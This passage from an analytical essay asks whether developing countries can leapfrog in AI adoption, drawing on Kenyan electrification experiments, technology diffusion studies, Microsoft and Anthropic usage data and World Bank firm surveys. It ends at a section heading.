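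Those workshops had skipped steam, and Japanese industry had overtaken America's in the share of factory power that came from electricity. The workshops could skip steam because they had no line shafts to scrap and because utilities were already selling them power. Without that supply, having no old machinery would have helped them little.

### What happened when Kenyan homes got cheap connections

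About 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa lacked electricity in 2014, and many of them lived close to a power line. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) covers 150 rural communities in western Kenya where 94.5% of households had no connection, though all were within 600 metres of a transformer. A connection usually cost $398, and most rural households in Kenya had an annual income below $1,000 per person.

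The researchers chose 2,289 unconnected households and randomly assigned their 150 communities to different connection prices. Households in 75 communities faced the usual price. The other 75 communities were split evenly between three lower prices, and households there had eight weeks to pay. They also got basic wiring, with a light socket and two power outlets, at no extra cost.

When an electricity connection cost $398, only 1.3% of households bought one. The share rose to 7.1% at $284 and 23.7% at $171, and almost every household accepted a free connection. Kenya's government had expected many more people to pay, and it later set the price at $171 in its national programme.

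Each connection cost an average of $1,226 to build. Lee and colleagues estimated that sharing poles and lines would reduce this to $739 if every household in a community joined. But from the prices people were willing to pay, they calculated that a connection was worth an average of only $147 to a household. Other benefits, such as gains to neighbours or children's later earnings, would have to be worth $593 a household to make up the difference.

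The researchers looked for such benefits about 16 and 32 months after households got power. More of the connected households owned televisions and irons, but the researchers found no clear effect on overall assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. People in these households reported being more satisfied with their lives. The researchers also found a moderate effect on total hours worked, but it could be due to chance, given how many outcomes they tested.

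The most likely reason is that connected households used very little electricity. By the second survey they were using about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with roughly 70 in homes that had been connected before the study and 190 in Nairobi. Lee and colleagues estimated the value of a connection at each level of use, under a range of assumptions about demand. At 10 kilowatt-hours a month, a connection was worth between $98 and $293 over its lifetime, far less than it cost to build. At Nairobi's level it was worth between $1,857 and $5,572. The wire is the same in both places, so the difference comes from whether households can afford appliances.

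The experiment probably understates how much people wanted electricity, because eight weeks is a short time to find $171. When asked about that price hypothetically, 58% of households said they would accept, but only 27% would if they had to pay within six weeks. Even the answers without a deadline imply an average value of about $447, well below the cost of a connection. People may overstate in a survey what they would pay, so the true value could be lower. Unreliable power and slow construction may also have reduced demand. The average household waited seven months for its connection.

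The results also apply only to homes near an existing line, not to factories, hospitals or whole regions. Earlier studies in other countries found substantial benefits from electrification, but most did not assign power at random. The places that got power may already have been richer or growing faster, which could explain some of the difference.

About 85% of the households in the comparison group already owned a mobile phone, although few had a grid connection. They didn't have to wait for the grid because a phone needs so little electricity that its owner can charge it at a neighbour's house or a shop, or from a car battery.

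### Whether off-grid solar counts as leapfrogging

Solar panels seem to be electricity's equivalent of the mobile phone, since they need no wire to the house. Only 3% of the unconnected Kenyan households had a home solar system at the start of the experiment, and about 14% of the comparison group had one by the later surveys. Lee and colleagues thought this was low, given that companies were promoting the systems heavily and usually sold them on credit.

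Whether such a system replaces the grid depends on how much power it supplies. With the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, a 50-watt panel produces 250 watt-hours, or about 7.5 kilowatt-hours a month before battery losses. That isn't far below the 11 kilowatt-hours that newly connected households took from the grid. For a family that wants a few lights, a radio and a charged phone, a small panel can do most of what a grid connection does.

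To match the average home in Nairobi, the family would need about 1,270 watts of panels, 25 times as many, and batteries for the evening. An electric iron typically draws 1,000 watts or more while it heats, so a small system can't run one. Burgess et al. (2020), in *Demand for Electricity on the Global Electrification Frontier*, note that other researchers have treated solar and grid power as imperfect substitutes for the rural poor, meaning that each can only partly replace the other.

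So a household with a small solar system has skipped the grid for lighting and phone charging, but it has not overtaken richer households, because it still uses a small fraction of the electricity they do. It can add panels as its income grows, and cheaper panels and batteries would make that easier. Like the newly connected Kenyan households, it is held back by the cost of using more electricity.

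### Shorter waits and wider gaps

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, across 139 countries and two centuries. They wanted to separate how late a technology arrived in a country from how intensively the country used it afterwards, because either could explain low use at any one date.

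Their method relies on the shape of the curve as a technology spreads. Use relative to national income climbs steeply at first and then levels off. A late start shifts the curve to the right, and a lower level of use shifts it down. Simplified, their equation is

ln(use / income) = *a* + *k* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*) + other terms,

where *t* is the year, *τ* the year of invention, *D* the adoption lag and *a* the country's own level of use. The number *k* is the same for every country, and the other terms allow for income per person and trends over time.

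Suppose someone invents a machine in 1900, and it reaches one country after 10 years and another after 50. In 1960 the two countries have had it for 50 years and 10 years, and the logarithms of those numbers differ by 1.61. By 2060 they have had it for 150 and 110 years, and the difference has shrunk to 0.31. Because the effect of a late start fades, a gap that lasts must come mostly from *a*. The lag is visible in how fast the curve is flattening. In 1960 another year adds 0.095 to the logarithm in the late country and only 0.020 in the early one.

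Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity of use combines reach and depth. For cars or phones, they count machines relative to the size of the economy, so a low figure can mean that few people have one or that each owner has fewer. Because they measure it relative to income, it also shows how far a country falls short of the level expected from its income alone.

The table gives their average lag for several technologies. It also shows how intensively the average country uses each one, as a share of the level in 17 rich countries. They call this group Western, although it includes Japan.

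| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Landline telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
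| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Skipping the landline brought telephones to countries sooner. Mobile phones reached the average country in less than a third of the time that electricity took, but the gap in how intensively countries used them was just as large. That gap may have narrowed since 2000, when Comin and Mestieri's comparison of incomes ends and all of Africa had only 16 million mobile subscriptions.

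Across all 25 technologies, adoption lags shrank faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. The trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 79 years to reach countries outside the Western group and 37 years to reach those within it. For a technology invented in 1980, the lags are about 14 and 11 years. The World Bank also reports shrinking lags for lower-income countries, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. Its internet figure is higher than Comin and Mestieri's six years partly because their average includes rich countries.

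Over the same span of inventions, intensity of use outside the Western group fell from about 55% of the Western level to 25%. This trend is much less regular than the one for lags. It accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity, and the table shows wider gaps for cars and landlines than for the newer mobile phones and computers. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop around 1860, but a steady decline fitted the data better. Their figures give no evidence that faster arrival brought equal use.

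Differences in intensity have large effects on income. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. When Comin and Mestieri fed their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in how technologies spread accounted for about three-quarters of that widening. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged, and one can't tell from their average whether the obstacle was the price of a connection, as in rural Kenya, or the layout of a factory.

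### What made phones easier to adopt than electricity

Mobile phones could replace landlines without using the landline network. They did need electricity, but phone companies supplied it at the towers, and customers needed only somewhere to charge their handsets. Heavy electricity use requires a grid, so someone has to build power stations and lines, and households then have to buy appliances. Poor countries can skip a technology that a newer one replaces, but they still have to provide whatever the newer one runs on.

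Phone service was also easy to buy in small amounts. People could share a handset and spend a few coins on credit, while the company recovered the cost of a tower from thousands of calls. The Kenyan households had to pay at least $171 before they could switch on a light. That is partly a pricing choice, since a utility could spread the cost of the connection over years of bills. Many households told Lee and colleagues they would accept such a payment plan, but roughly as many said yes to expensive plans as to cheap ones, which makes the answers hard to trust. In Japanese workshops, electricity was easier to buy in small amounts than steam power, because a weaver could buy a small motor but not a share of a steam engine.

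Finally, using a phone required almost no reorganisation. A grain trader in Niger could call a second market before deciding where to sell, and otherwise carry on as before. An American mill owner could install a motor just as easily, but had to rebuild the mill to get most of the benefit. The Japanese weaver who bought the same kind of motor avoided this problem because there was no mill to rebuild. Firms adopting AI may face the same difficulty as the mill owner.

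## Where people use AI and how closely use follows income

Debit card ownership rises steadily with a country's income, but mobile payment use falls as income rises among middle-income countries, so some poorer countries are ahead of much richer ones in mobile payments. If AI lets poorer countries leapfrog in the same way, its use should also fall as income rises over some part of the income range.

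### The latest estimates

Microsoft's most recent estimates of AI User Share cover April to June 2026. They came out on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The second-quarter figures below come from press reports in Thailand, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China: RYT9 (2026), Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), respectively. The Chinese report gives the UAE's figure as 70.1%, which is from the previous quarter.

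| Economy or group | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
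| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Microsoft groups richer economies as the Global North and poorer ones as the Global South. The three averages at the bottom of the table imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. People in the South are much less likely to use AI, but they are so numerous that they make up about two-thirds of all users.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening gap in AI use between the North and the South, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio between their rates hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both. The North's rate was 1.75 times the South's at the start of that period and 1.78 times at the end.

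AI use is growing much faster than that in some middle-income countries. Microsoft lists the fifteen economies with the largest proportional increases in AI User Share between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The top three are South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Most of the others are middle-income countries, including Mongolia, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, and none of the fifteen is in Africa. Fast growth from a low base still adds few users, though. Thailand's share rose from about 9% of working-age people to 12.4%, while South Korea's rose from about 26% to 37.1%.

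### ChatGPT's traffic and its users

The World Bank found that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But it also found that by April 2025, about 25% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

Middle-income countries can have a large share of AI traffic and a low rate of use because they have roughly three times as many internet users as high-income countries. About 25 out of 100 internet users in high-income countries use ChatGPT, compared with about 16 out of 300 in middle-income countries. Middle-income countries therefore have nearly two-fifths of these ChatGPT users, even though an internet user there is only about a fifth as likely to be one. Their share of traffic was higher, at half,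 but that figure counted visits rather than users and dates from two years earlier. Because a large share of traffic mostly reflects a large population, usage rates are the better measure of leapfrogging.

Those rates rise with each step up in income. If ChatGPT were spreading like mobile payments, they would fall at some point. The rise between the two middle-income groups is small, and China may be one reason, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. China has about half the internet users in the upper-middle-income group. If the World Bank's calculation includes them, the rate in the rest of the group would be around twice the reported figure, and the rise with income would be smoother.

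AI use differs much less with income in Microsoft's data than in the World Bank's. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter AI User Shares by those figures gives rough rates of 31% and 23% among people who are online. The North's rate is 1.3 times the South's, whereas the World Bank's rate for high-income countries is more than four times that of either middle-income group.

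Several differences could account for this. Microsoft's figures are almost a year newer and count other AI tools besides ChatGPT. Its assumptions about computers and phones also tend to raise the estimates for poorer countries, while the World Bank's figures miss anyone who uses only a rival to ChatGPT. The true gap among internet users probably lies between the two estimates. Misra and colleagues still found a strong correlation between AI User Share and GDP, so both measures show use rising with income, though they differ on how steeply.

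### Anthropic's estimate for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) put a number on the relationship for its own chatbot. Using a sample of one million conversations from November 2025, it found that 1% more GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. As a formula,

use per person = *A* × (GDP per person)^0.7,

where *A* is the same for every country. Doubling income multiplies predicted use by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. A country ten times as rich as another should use Claude about five times as much.

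According to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, high-income countries average 2.02 on the Anthropic AI Usage Index, about four times the middle-income average. Every other income group averages below 1.

Anthropic concluded that income explains the uneven use of AI well. Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project disagreed within days. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, he divided the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. In an accompanying blog post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), he wrote that the relationship "largely evaporates" for middle-income countries. His results for November 2025 were as follows.

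| Countries | Slope | Standard error | Variation in use that income accounts for | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.06 | 56% | 116 |
| Poorest third | 0.85 | 0.18 | 37% | 39 |
| Middle third, with the Seychelles | 0.73 | 0.44 | 7% | 38 |
| Middle third, without the Seychelles | 0.44 | 0.16 | 17% | 37 |
| Richest third | 0.67 | 0.16 | 33% | 39 |

The slope is the percentage rise in use that goes with 1% more income. The Seychelles has an index many times that of any other country with a similar income, and Strauss thinks much of its traffic probably comes from people elsewhere using virtual private networks. He argues that Anthropic should have left the country out, which seems right.

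Leaving out the Seychelles weakens his own case, however. Strauss thinks the version of the data that includes it is wrong, but only in that version is the middle-income slope so imprecise that it could be zero. Without the Seychelles, the slope is smaller but clearly above zero, and chance alone would produce one that far from zero only about 1% of the time.

Strauss's figures also don't establish that the relationship is weaker in the middle group than in the others. A slope of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.16 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.8, including Anthropic's 0.71. Strauss fitted another model to the August 2025 data that lets the slope differ between groups while pulling the three estimates towards each other. It gave a range of 0.33 to 0.74 for the overall slope, which is nearly three times as wide as Anthropic's range but still well above zero.

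The low share of variation that income explains is also weaker evidence than it seems, because countries in the same income group differ less in income, which leaves income less able to explain differences in use. In the middle group, GDP per working-age person ranges from $9,273 in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland, a ratio of about four. With a slope of 0.44, Poland would use Claude about 1.9 times as much per person as South Africa, and with a slope of 0.71, about 2.7 times as much. Differences in language, schooling or the popularity of ChatGPT could easily hide a gap of either size.

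The slopes can't establish Strauss's other, more hopeful conclusion, that middle-income countries such as Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia are adopting AI beyond what their wealth predicts. A gentle slope means that use differs little between the poorer and richer countries in the group, which could be true whether they are all above the worldwide line or all below it.

His criticism of what Anthropic measured is stronger. Claude is one product, and ChatGPT is far more popular with consumers, so low use of Claude may only mean that people chose something else. Education, internet access and the kinds of work people do also vary with GDP per person, so the 0.7 figure describes how Claude use and income go together but can't be used to estimate how much AI use would rise if a country's economy grew.

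### Closer to cards than to mobile payments

Incomes in Strauss's middle group range from roughly $6,000 to $25,000 per head of the whole population. This lies within the range where Han and Wang found mobile payment use falling as countries got richer, although they measured income in older prices, so the figures don't match exactly. Claude use, by contrast, rises with income across the middle group. It rises fastest among the poorest third of countries, which include India and Indonesia.

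The link between income and Claude use is also more like the one for debit cards than the one for mobile payments. Income accounts for 81% of the variation between countries in debit card ownership. It accounted for 71% of the variation in Claude use in August 2025 and 56% in November. For mobile payments, it accounted for only about 7%, even after Han and Wang dropped the countries with few users and sorted the rest by income.

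In the mobile payment model, use fell with income because people in richer countries already had cards that did almost the same job. None of these AI measures dips in a similar way as income rises. Either people with computers and search engines gain much more from a chatbot than card holders gained from paying by phone, or richer countries have other advantages that outweigh their lack of need for one. Income data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

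### No sign yet of countries catching up

Anthropic compared use in August and November 2025 and found no evidence that low-use countries, which tend to be poorer, were catching up or that high-use ones were pulling away. Three months is a short time, but American states did become more alike in their use over the same period, which suggests what catching up would look like in these data.

Anthropic's model of catching up is

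index now = (index three months ago)^β.

A β of 1 means the indexes stay the same, while a lower β means they all move towards 1, where use is in proportion to population. A simple estimate for the states gave a β of about 0.77, but random error in the data makes such estimates too low. A state whose August index was high by chance would probably have a lower one in November even if nobody there had changed their habits. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August index from the jobs its people do, which raised the estimate to about 0.89.

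If 0.89 of the gap, measured in logarithms, remains after each quarter, half of it disappears in about six quarters. India's index would rise from 0.27 in August 2025 to about 0.52 eighteen months later if countries converged as fast as the states seemed to. Anthropic found no such convergence between countries, and even its figures for the states are uncertain.

Strauss argues that a single measure of inequality can hide differences in growth, so he looked at the median change in each income group over the same three months. It was 26% in the richest third of countries, 14% in the middle third and 22% in the poorest. These figures don't show the poorest countries either catching up or falling far behind, and Strauss calls the comparison inconclusive. Because the index is relative, such widespread gains mean that some countries with many users must have lost ground.

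### Countries above and below the line

The Gulf states use AI far more than their income predicts on one measure and less on another. The UAE has the highest share of AI users in the world on Microsoft's AI User Share, more than twice the American figure, although the UAE is poorer. Qatar is tenth with 43.5%. Saudi Arabia rose five places in the second quarter to 25th, the largest climb of any country, with 31.4%. Strauss found that the Gulf states used less Claude than their wealth would suggest, while Israel used about three times as much as its wealth would suggest. On Microsoft's measure, Israel was only 13th in the first quarter, behind Qatar.

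The kinds of work people do may explain part of this. Among American states, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use, and Anthropic found a less clear relationship with income. Countries with many programmers, such as Israel, probably have a high index for the same reason. In the Gulf, a large share of people may use AI fairly lightly, or use chatbots other than Claude.

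The United States seems to show the reverse pattern, with fewer users than its income suggests but heavier use. It ranks 21st on AI User Share, up from 24th in late 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* cites the country as evidence that leading in AI models and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide use. Denmark's AI User Share in the first quarter was 31.2%, almost the same as the American share of 31.3%. But Denmark's index for Claude was 2.1 in November 2025, compared with 3.62 for the United States that August. Claude is an American product, which may explain some of the difference.

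India's use of Claude is close to what its income would predict. At market exchange rates, American GDP per working-age person is roughly 33 times India's. With a slope of 0.7, Americans would be expected to use Claude about twelve times as much as Indians, and they actually use it about thirteen times as much. The other large poorer countries that Appel and colleagues highlight also rank in order of income, with Indonesia at 0.36 and Nigeria at 0.2. The gap looks smaller among businesses, since about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI compared with 43% in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

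Brazil's reputation as an unusually keen adopter is harder to support. Strauss names it among the countries that use AI more than their income would predict, but his slopes cannot establish that, and he also found that its use of Claude fell between August and November 2025. Brazilians may have moved to ChatGPT or another rival. Brazil does stand out in what people use Claude for. Coursework generally takes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and work and personal matters a larger share in richer ones. Anthropic suggests that the first users in poorer countries tend to be students and people with specific technical needs, and that others join later. But Brazil and the Balkans have the highest shares of work use in the world, so Brazil's mix of uses looks more like a rich country's, though its level of use may not.

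### Which countries have overtaken richer ones

Twenty economies have a larger share of people using AI than the United States, and most of them have lower incomes per person. In the first quarter they included Hungary, where 32.2% of people used AI and GDP per person is little more than a quarter of the American level. But the World Bank classes all twenty as high-income. In most of them nearly everyone is online, and none is the kind of country people have in mind when they talk about leapfrogging.

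A few better examples rank below the top twenty. Jordan, a middle-income country, was 28th in the second quarter. It must have been ahead of Japan, where GDP per person is about seven times as high, because Japan was 48th in the first quarter and no country climbed more than five places between the two. South Africa was also just ahead of Japan in the first quarter, with 23.1% against 22.5%, IT-Online reported. Japan gained 2.2 points in the next three months, so South Africa may since have fallen behind.

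Jordan and South Africa overtook Japan partly because Japan has been one of the slowest rich countries to take up AI. They are also exceptions among middle-income countries. Thailand, for example, is richer than Jordan, but its share is only about half of Japan's.

No low-income country appears to have done the same. ChatGPT reached only 0.7% of internet users in these countries, where far fewer people are online. Microsoft's data is a poor way to spot an exception because it lists many African countries at their region's average.

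## Whether old infrastructure holds AI back or carries it

In Han and Wang's model of payments, a poorer country can overtake a richer one only if the new technology is barely better than one most people in the richer country already have. For mobile payments, that older technology was the bank card. People who expect AI to spread the same way usually have one of two equivalents of the card in mind.

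AI might let countries skip two things: experts and old software. Someone with no doctor or agronomist within reach should gain more from a chatbot than someone who can phone one, just as cash users gained more from mobile payments than card holders did. A firm that never bought software has no old systems to scrap and none to connect AI to. In *Note on the Four Lenses of AI Adoption in Developing Economies*, Bhatia, Antoni and Ciesinski (2025) describe entrepreneurs in Brazil and Africa who build AI into WhatsApp and other everyday tools, "often leapfrogging legacy infrastructure constraints". *Accelerating AI investment in emerging markets*, by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, draws a similar lesson from mobile money and off-grid solar, but adds that leapfrogging is neither automatic nor guaranteed.

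### What plays the part of the bank card

Phone payments can replace card payments, but AI usually works through a company's software instead of replacing it. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself, can't chase unpaid invoices without a list of them, and a chatbot can't tell a customer what is in stock without stock records. A firm that already keeps these records digitally can therefore get more out of AI than one that doesn't.

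Old software can still make AI harder to adopt because someone has to connect the two, and that may cost an established firm more than a new one that chose its software with AI in mind. Han and Wang estimated the opposite for payments, where starting to pay by phone cost card holders less than half of what it cost people without a card. Old software may raise both the cost of adopting AI and the savings from it, so we can't tell from their model alone whether firms with more old software will use AI more or less.

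Paper records are the closest equivalent in AI adoption to cash in mobile payments. A shopkeeper who keeps her accounts in a notebook can still ask a chatbot to write an advertisement. But if she wants AI to manage her accounts, she first has to digitize them, which a rival who uses a spreadsheet has already done. M-PESA customers didn't have this problem, because an agent could turn their cash into electronic money on the spot.

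Experts are a better match for payment cards, because a chatbot can replace some of what they do. It can give a parent with a sick child or a farmer with spotted leaves some of the same help as a doctor or farm adviser. If this were the main use of AI, the model would predict that use, as with mobile payments, would rise with income while people were still acquiring phones, then fall as doctors and advisers became easier to reach. None of the AI measures shows such a fall.

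One reason is that experts use AI too, and a tool for planning lessons, for example, is most useful in a country that has teachers. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gives examples of teachers using AI to plan lessons and nurses using it to track patients, drawn from Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria, the Philippines and Uzbekistan. It describes AI in these roles as closer to a co-worker or coach than a replacement.

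Rich countries also have more of the office work that generative AI does well. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, also predicts that poorer countries will gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. But the difference in jobs explains only part of the gap in AI use. By the World Bank's figures, the share of jobs that suit AI is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

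Poor countries are short of experts but have plenty of cheap labour for other work, which weakens the case for AI that saves time. Some shops in rich countries use cameras and sensors to let customers leave without stopping at a till. The World Bank points out that developing countries rarely install them because cashiers cost less. Garment makers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom buy automated sewing equipment for the same reason, although it has existed for decades. If a chatbot saves a clerk an hour, the employer saves an hour's wages, which might be $1 in one country and $30 in another.

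### Whether firms with less software adopt AI faster

The World Bank surveyed about 4,200 formal firms with five or more workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. The table compares the average for the six developing countries with the American figure.

| Firms using AI in 2026 | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 24% |
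| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more | 27% | 51% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 5 to 19 workers | 8% | 14% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more | 14% | 42% |

Larger American firms use AI far more than any other group in the table, even though they probably have the most old software. Their lead is greatest for agents, which depend most on a firm's other systems. Old software may still slow these firms down, but not enough to cancel out the advantages of having more money and more specialists.

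Firms in developing countries aren't short of basic software either. The World Bank averaged the shares of firms with a website, a messaging app and standard office software. On this measure, small firms in the six countries were only 3 percentage points behind American ones, and larger firms were 6 points behind. In the use of any kind of AI, small firms were 9 points behind and larger firms 24.

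The Nigerian results come closest to a test of whether paper records help firms adopt AI. Among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% use AI, mostly through chatbots on phones. The World Bank takes this as a sign that even unlikely firms can adopt AI quickly, which seems fair. But it also reports that AI use among all Nigerian firms is similar to the American level, and 34% of American firms use chatbots alone. Firms with paper records therefore appear to be behind other Nigerian firms. By contrast, in Han and Wang's model of mobile payments, people who pay in cash adopt at much lower incomes than card holders do.

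Studies of richer countries also find that earlier technology helps. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) finds that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones in firms across 15 OECD countries. *Technological path-dependency in AI adoption* (Brunetti, Dughera and Ricci, 2025) finds that Italian firms were more likely to adopt AI if they had already invested in other advanced digital technologies. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms' digital investments for remote work predict their adoption of generative AI. That paper measures adoption by job advertisements that mention generative AI skills, so it misses employees who just use a chatbot.

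*Exploring the Drivers and Performance Impacts of Advanced Digital Technologies* uses official data from Chile, Colombia and Ecuador and finds that larger firms with more skilled staff adopt cloud computing and AI earlier, as they do in Europe and the United States. Research by Cirera, Comin, Cruz and Lee (2026) and related work, cited by the World Bank, finds that firms in poorer countries increasingly have access to sophisticated technologies but use them less intensively than firms in rich countries.

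These results don't prove that buying software causes a firm to adopt AI. A well-managed firm is likely to do both, and the surveys can't fully separate the effects of good management from those of good software. But if having no software were a large advantage, some sign of it should appear in these results, and they show none.

### How often firms skip a technology

Before generative AI became widespread, the economists Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin and Marcio Cruz tested how often firms leapfrog, in the sense of skipping a stage. Brookings' *Leapfrogging is rare* summarises their survey of over 300 technologies at more than 13,000 firms in 11 countries. The economists treated large firms as early adopters and small firms as late ones. If late adopters were skipping ahead, small firms should be about as likely as large ones to use the newest technology.

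Mobile phones passed this test, but most other technologies did not, from software for designing clothes to systems for managing a shop's stock. Small firms were further behind in using more sophisticated technologies. The test is indirect, since a small firm might lack design software only because it has little to design.

The World Bank's *Bridging the Technological Divide*, the book that presents the survey, attributes the exception to the cost of adding customers, which is much lower for mobile phones than for landlines, though both need large investments at the start. The same explanation could apply to chatbots, because AI companies also spend heavily to build a model and can then add users cheaply. On this reasoning, chatbots should have spread as evenly as mobile phones.

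Leapfrogging has been only partial. In the six developing countries, small firms are 63% as likely as larger ones to use a chatbot, compared with 47% in the United States. The relative gap is narrower in the developing countries mainly because larger firms there use so little AI. For agents and automated processes, the figures are 57% in the developing countries and 33% in the United States.

### Whether new firms have an advantage

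The argument that having little to replace is an advantage looks stronger for new firms than for poor countries. The World Bank reports that among developing-country firms backed by venture capital or private equity, those founded after 2015 are almost twice as likely to use AI as similar older ones. The Bank also argues that firms built around AI from the start avoid the costly reorganisation that older firms face, as Japan's small weaving workshops did when they adopted electricity. But the Bank doesn't measure how much new firms save, and some young firms with investors exist to sell AI.

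Figures that include investor-backed firms can make AI use in poorer countries look more common than it is. An IFC survey of more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries found that about 40% used AI, according to African Business' *AI Begins to Take Root in Emerging Market Firms* (2026). Nearly a quarter used it both in their own operations and in what they sold. But the sample included companies backed by investment funds with links to the IFC, and such companies are hardly typical. Olarte and Graf's *How AI travels* describes a few firms that experiment heavily while the rest adopt slowly.

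Rich countries have new firms too, so a poor country gains an advantage only if new firms make up a larger share of its economy than of theirs. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A market stall that has no old software is very different from a start-up that chose to do without it.

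There is little direct evidence that old systems slow AI down. Firms told the World Bank that their main reasons for not adopting AI were a lack of knowledge and high costs. For governments, the most common barriers were the quality and availability of data. Old systems can cause data problems when they don't share records with each other, but missing or handwritten records cause them too. Governments at every income level already have computer systems for managing information, though few use AI, so even poor governments often have old systems to deal with.

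### Electricity, internet access and phones

The World Bank notes that AI has spread quickly because it runs on devices and services that people already had. People without those devices and services have to wait. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, finds policymakers enthusiastic about leapfrogging but also quotes Elumelu, who objected in 2025 that people shouldn't even be talking about AI while the continent lacks ordinary electricity.

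The World Bank similarly argues, more generally, that countries can skip a single-purpose technology, such as the landline, but find it hard to skip a general-purpose one because each builds on the last. Its examples are steam, which came before electricity, and electricity, which came before computers. The first example is weak, since the Japanese workshops skipped steam. They could do so because electricity did the same job. AI doesn't do the job of electricity or the internet, so a country can't use it to skip either.

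In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and only about a quarter are online. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet access. About 3.1 billion of them live within reach of a mobile broadband signal but are offline for other reasons, including cost. The remaining 300 million have no signal, so more towers alone would connect fewer than a tenth of the people who lack access.

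Most of the gap in AI use would also remain if everyone were online. In low-income countries, about 0.7% of internet users were using ChatGPT in April 2025. With a quarter of people online, that is roughly 0.2% of the population. If everyone were online and used it at the same rate, the share would rise to only 0.7%, whereas it would reach about 6% if current internet users matched the 25% rate of those in high-income countries. These figures leave out other chatbots, but they suggest that something besides a missing connection is holding back most of the people who could already use AI. It could be language, schooling, the kind of work they do or the price of data.

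Price affects whether people go online and how they use the internet. Text needs far less data than video or long spoken conversations. If a typed question and its answer take 100 kilobytes, including the rest of the page, one gigabyte is enough for 10,000 such exchanges. People who are already online can therefore ask a chatbot questions at little cost, but those who can't afford to go online are shut out of nearly every AI app.

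More people have phones than internet connections. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) cites the World Bank's Global Findex survey, in which 84% of adults in low- and middle-income countries owned a mobile phone. Three-quarters of those phones were smartphones, so about 63% of adults owned one, though the share is much lower in the poorest countries. In low- and middle-income countries, 90% of internet users go online by phone. Lacking a laptop is therefore less of a barrier to trying a chatbot, but it is still a barrier to much office work.

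Electricity may be slower to improve than phone service because suppliers have different incentives. The World Bank explains that many state-owned utilities have to sell power to rural households below market price. Governments owe them the difference but often pay late or dispute the amount, and many customers don't pay their bills. Each extra unit sold then adds to the utilities' losses, so they limit supply to a few hours. Mobile phone companies, by contrast, profited from extra customers.

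Fixing one shortage can also expose another. When Google Health gave clinics an AI tool to screen for an eye disease caused by diabetes, the tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics. One clinic lost its internet connection for two hours during the study.

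### Small AI by voice call and text message

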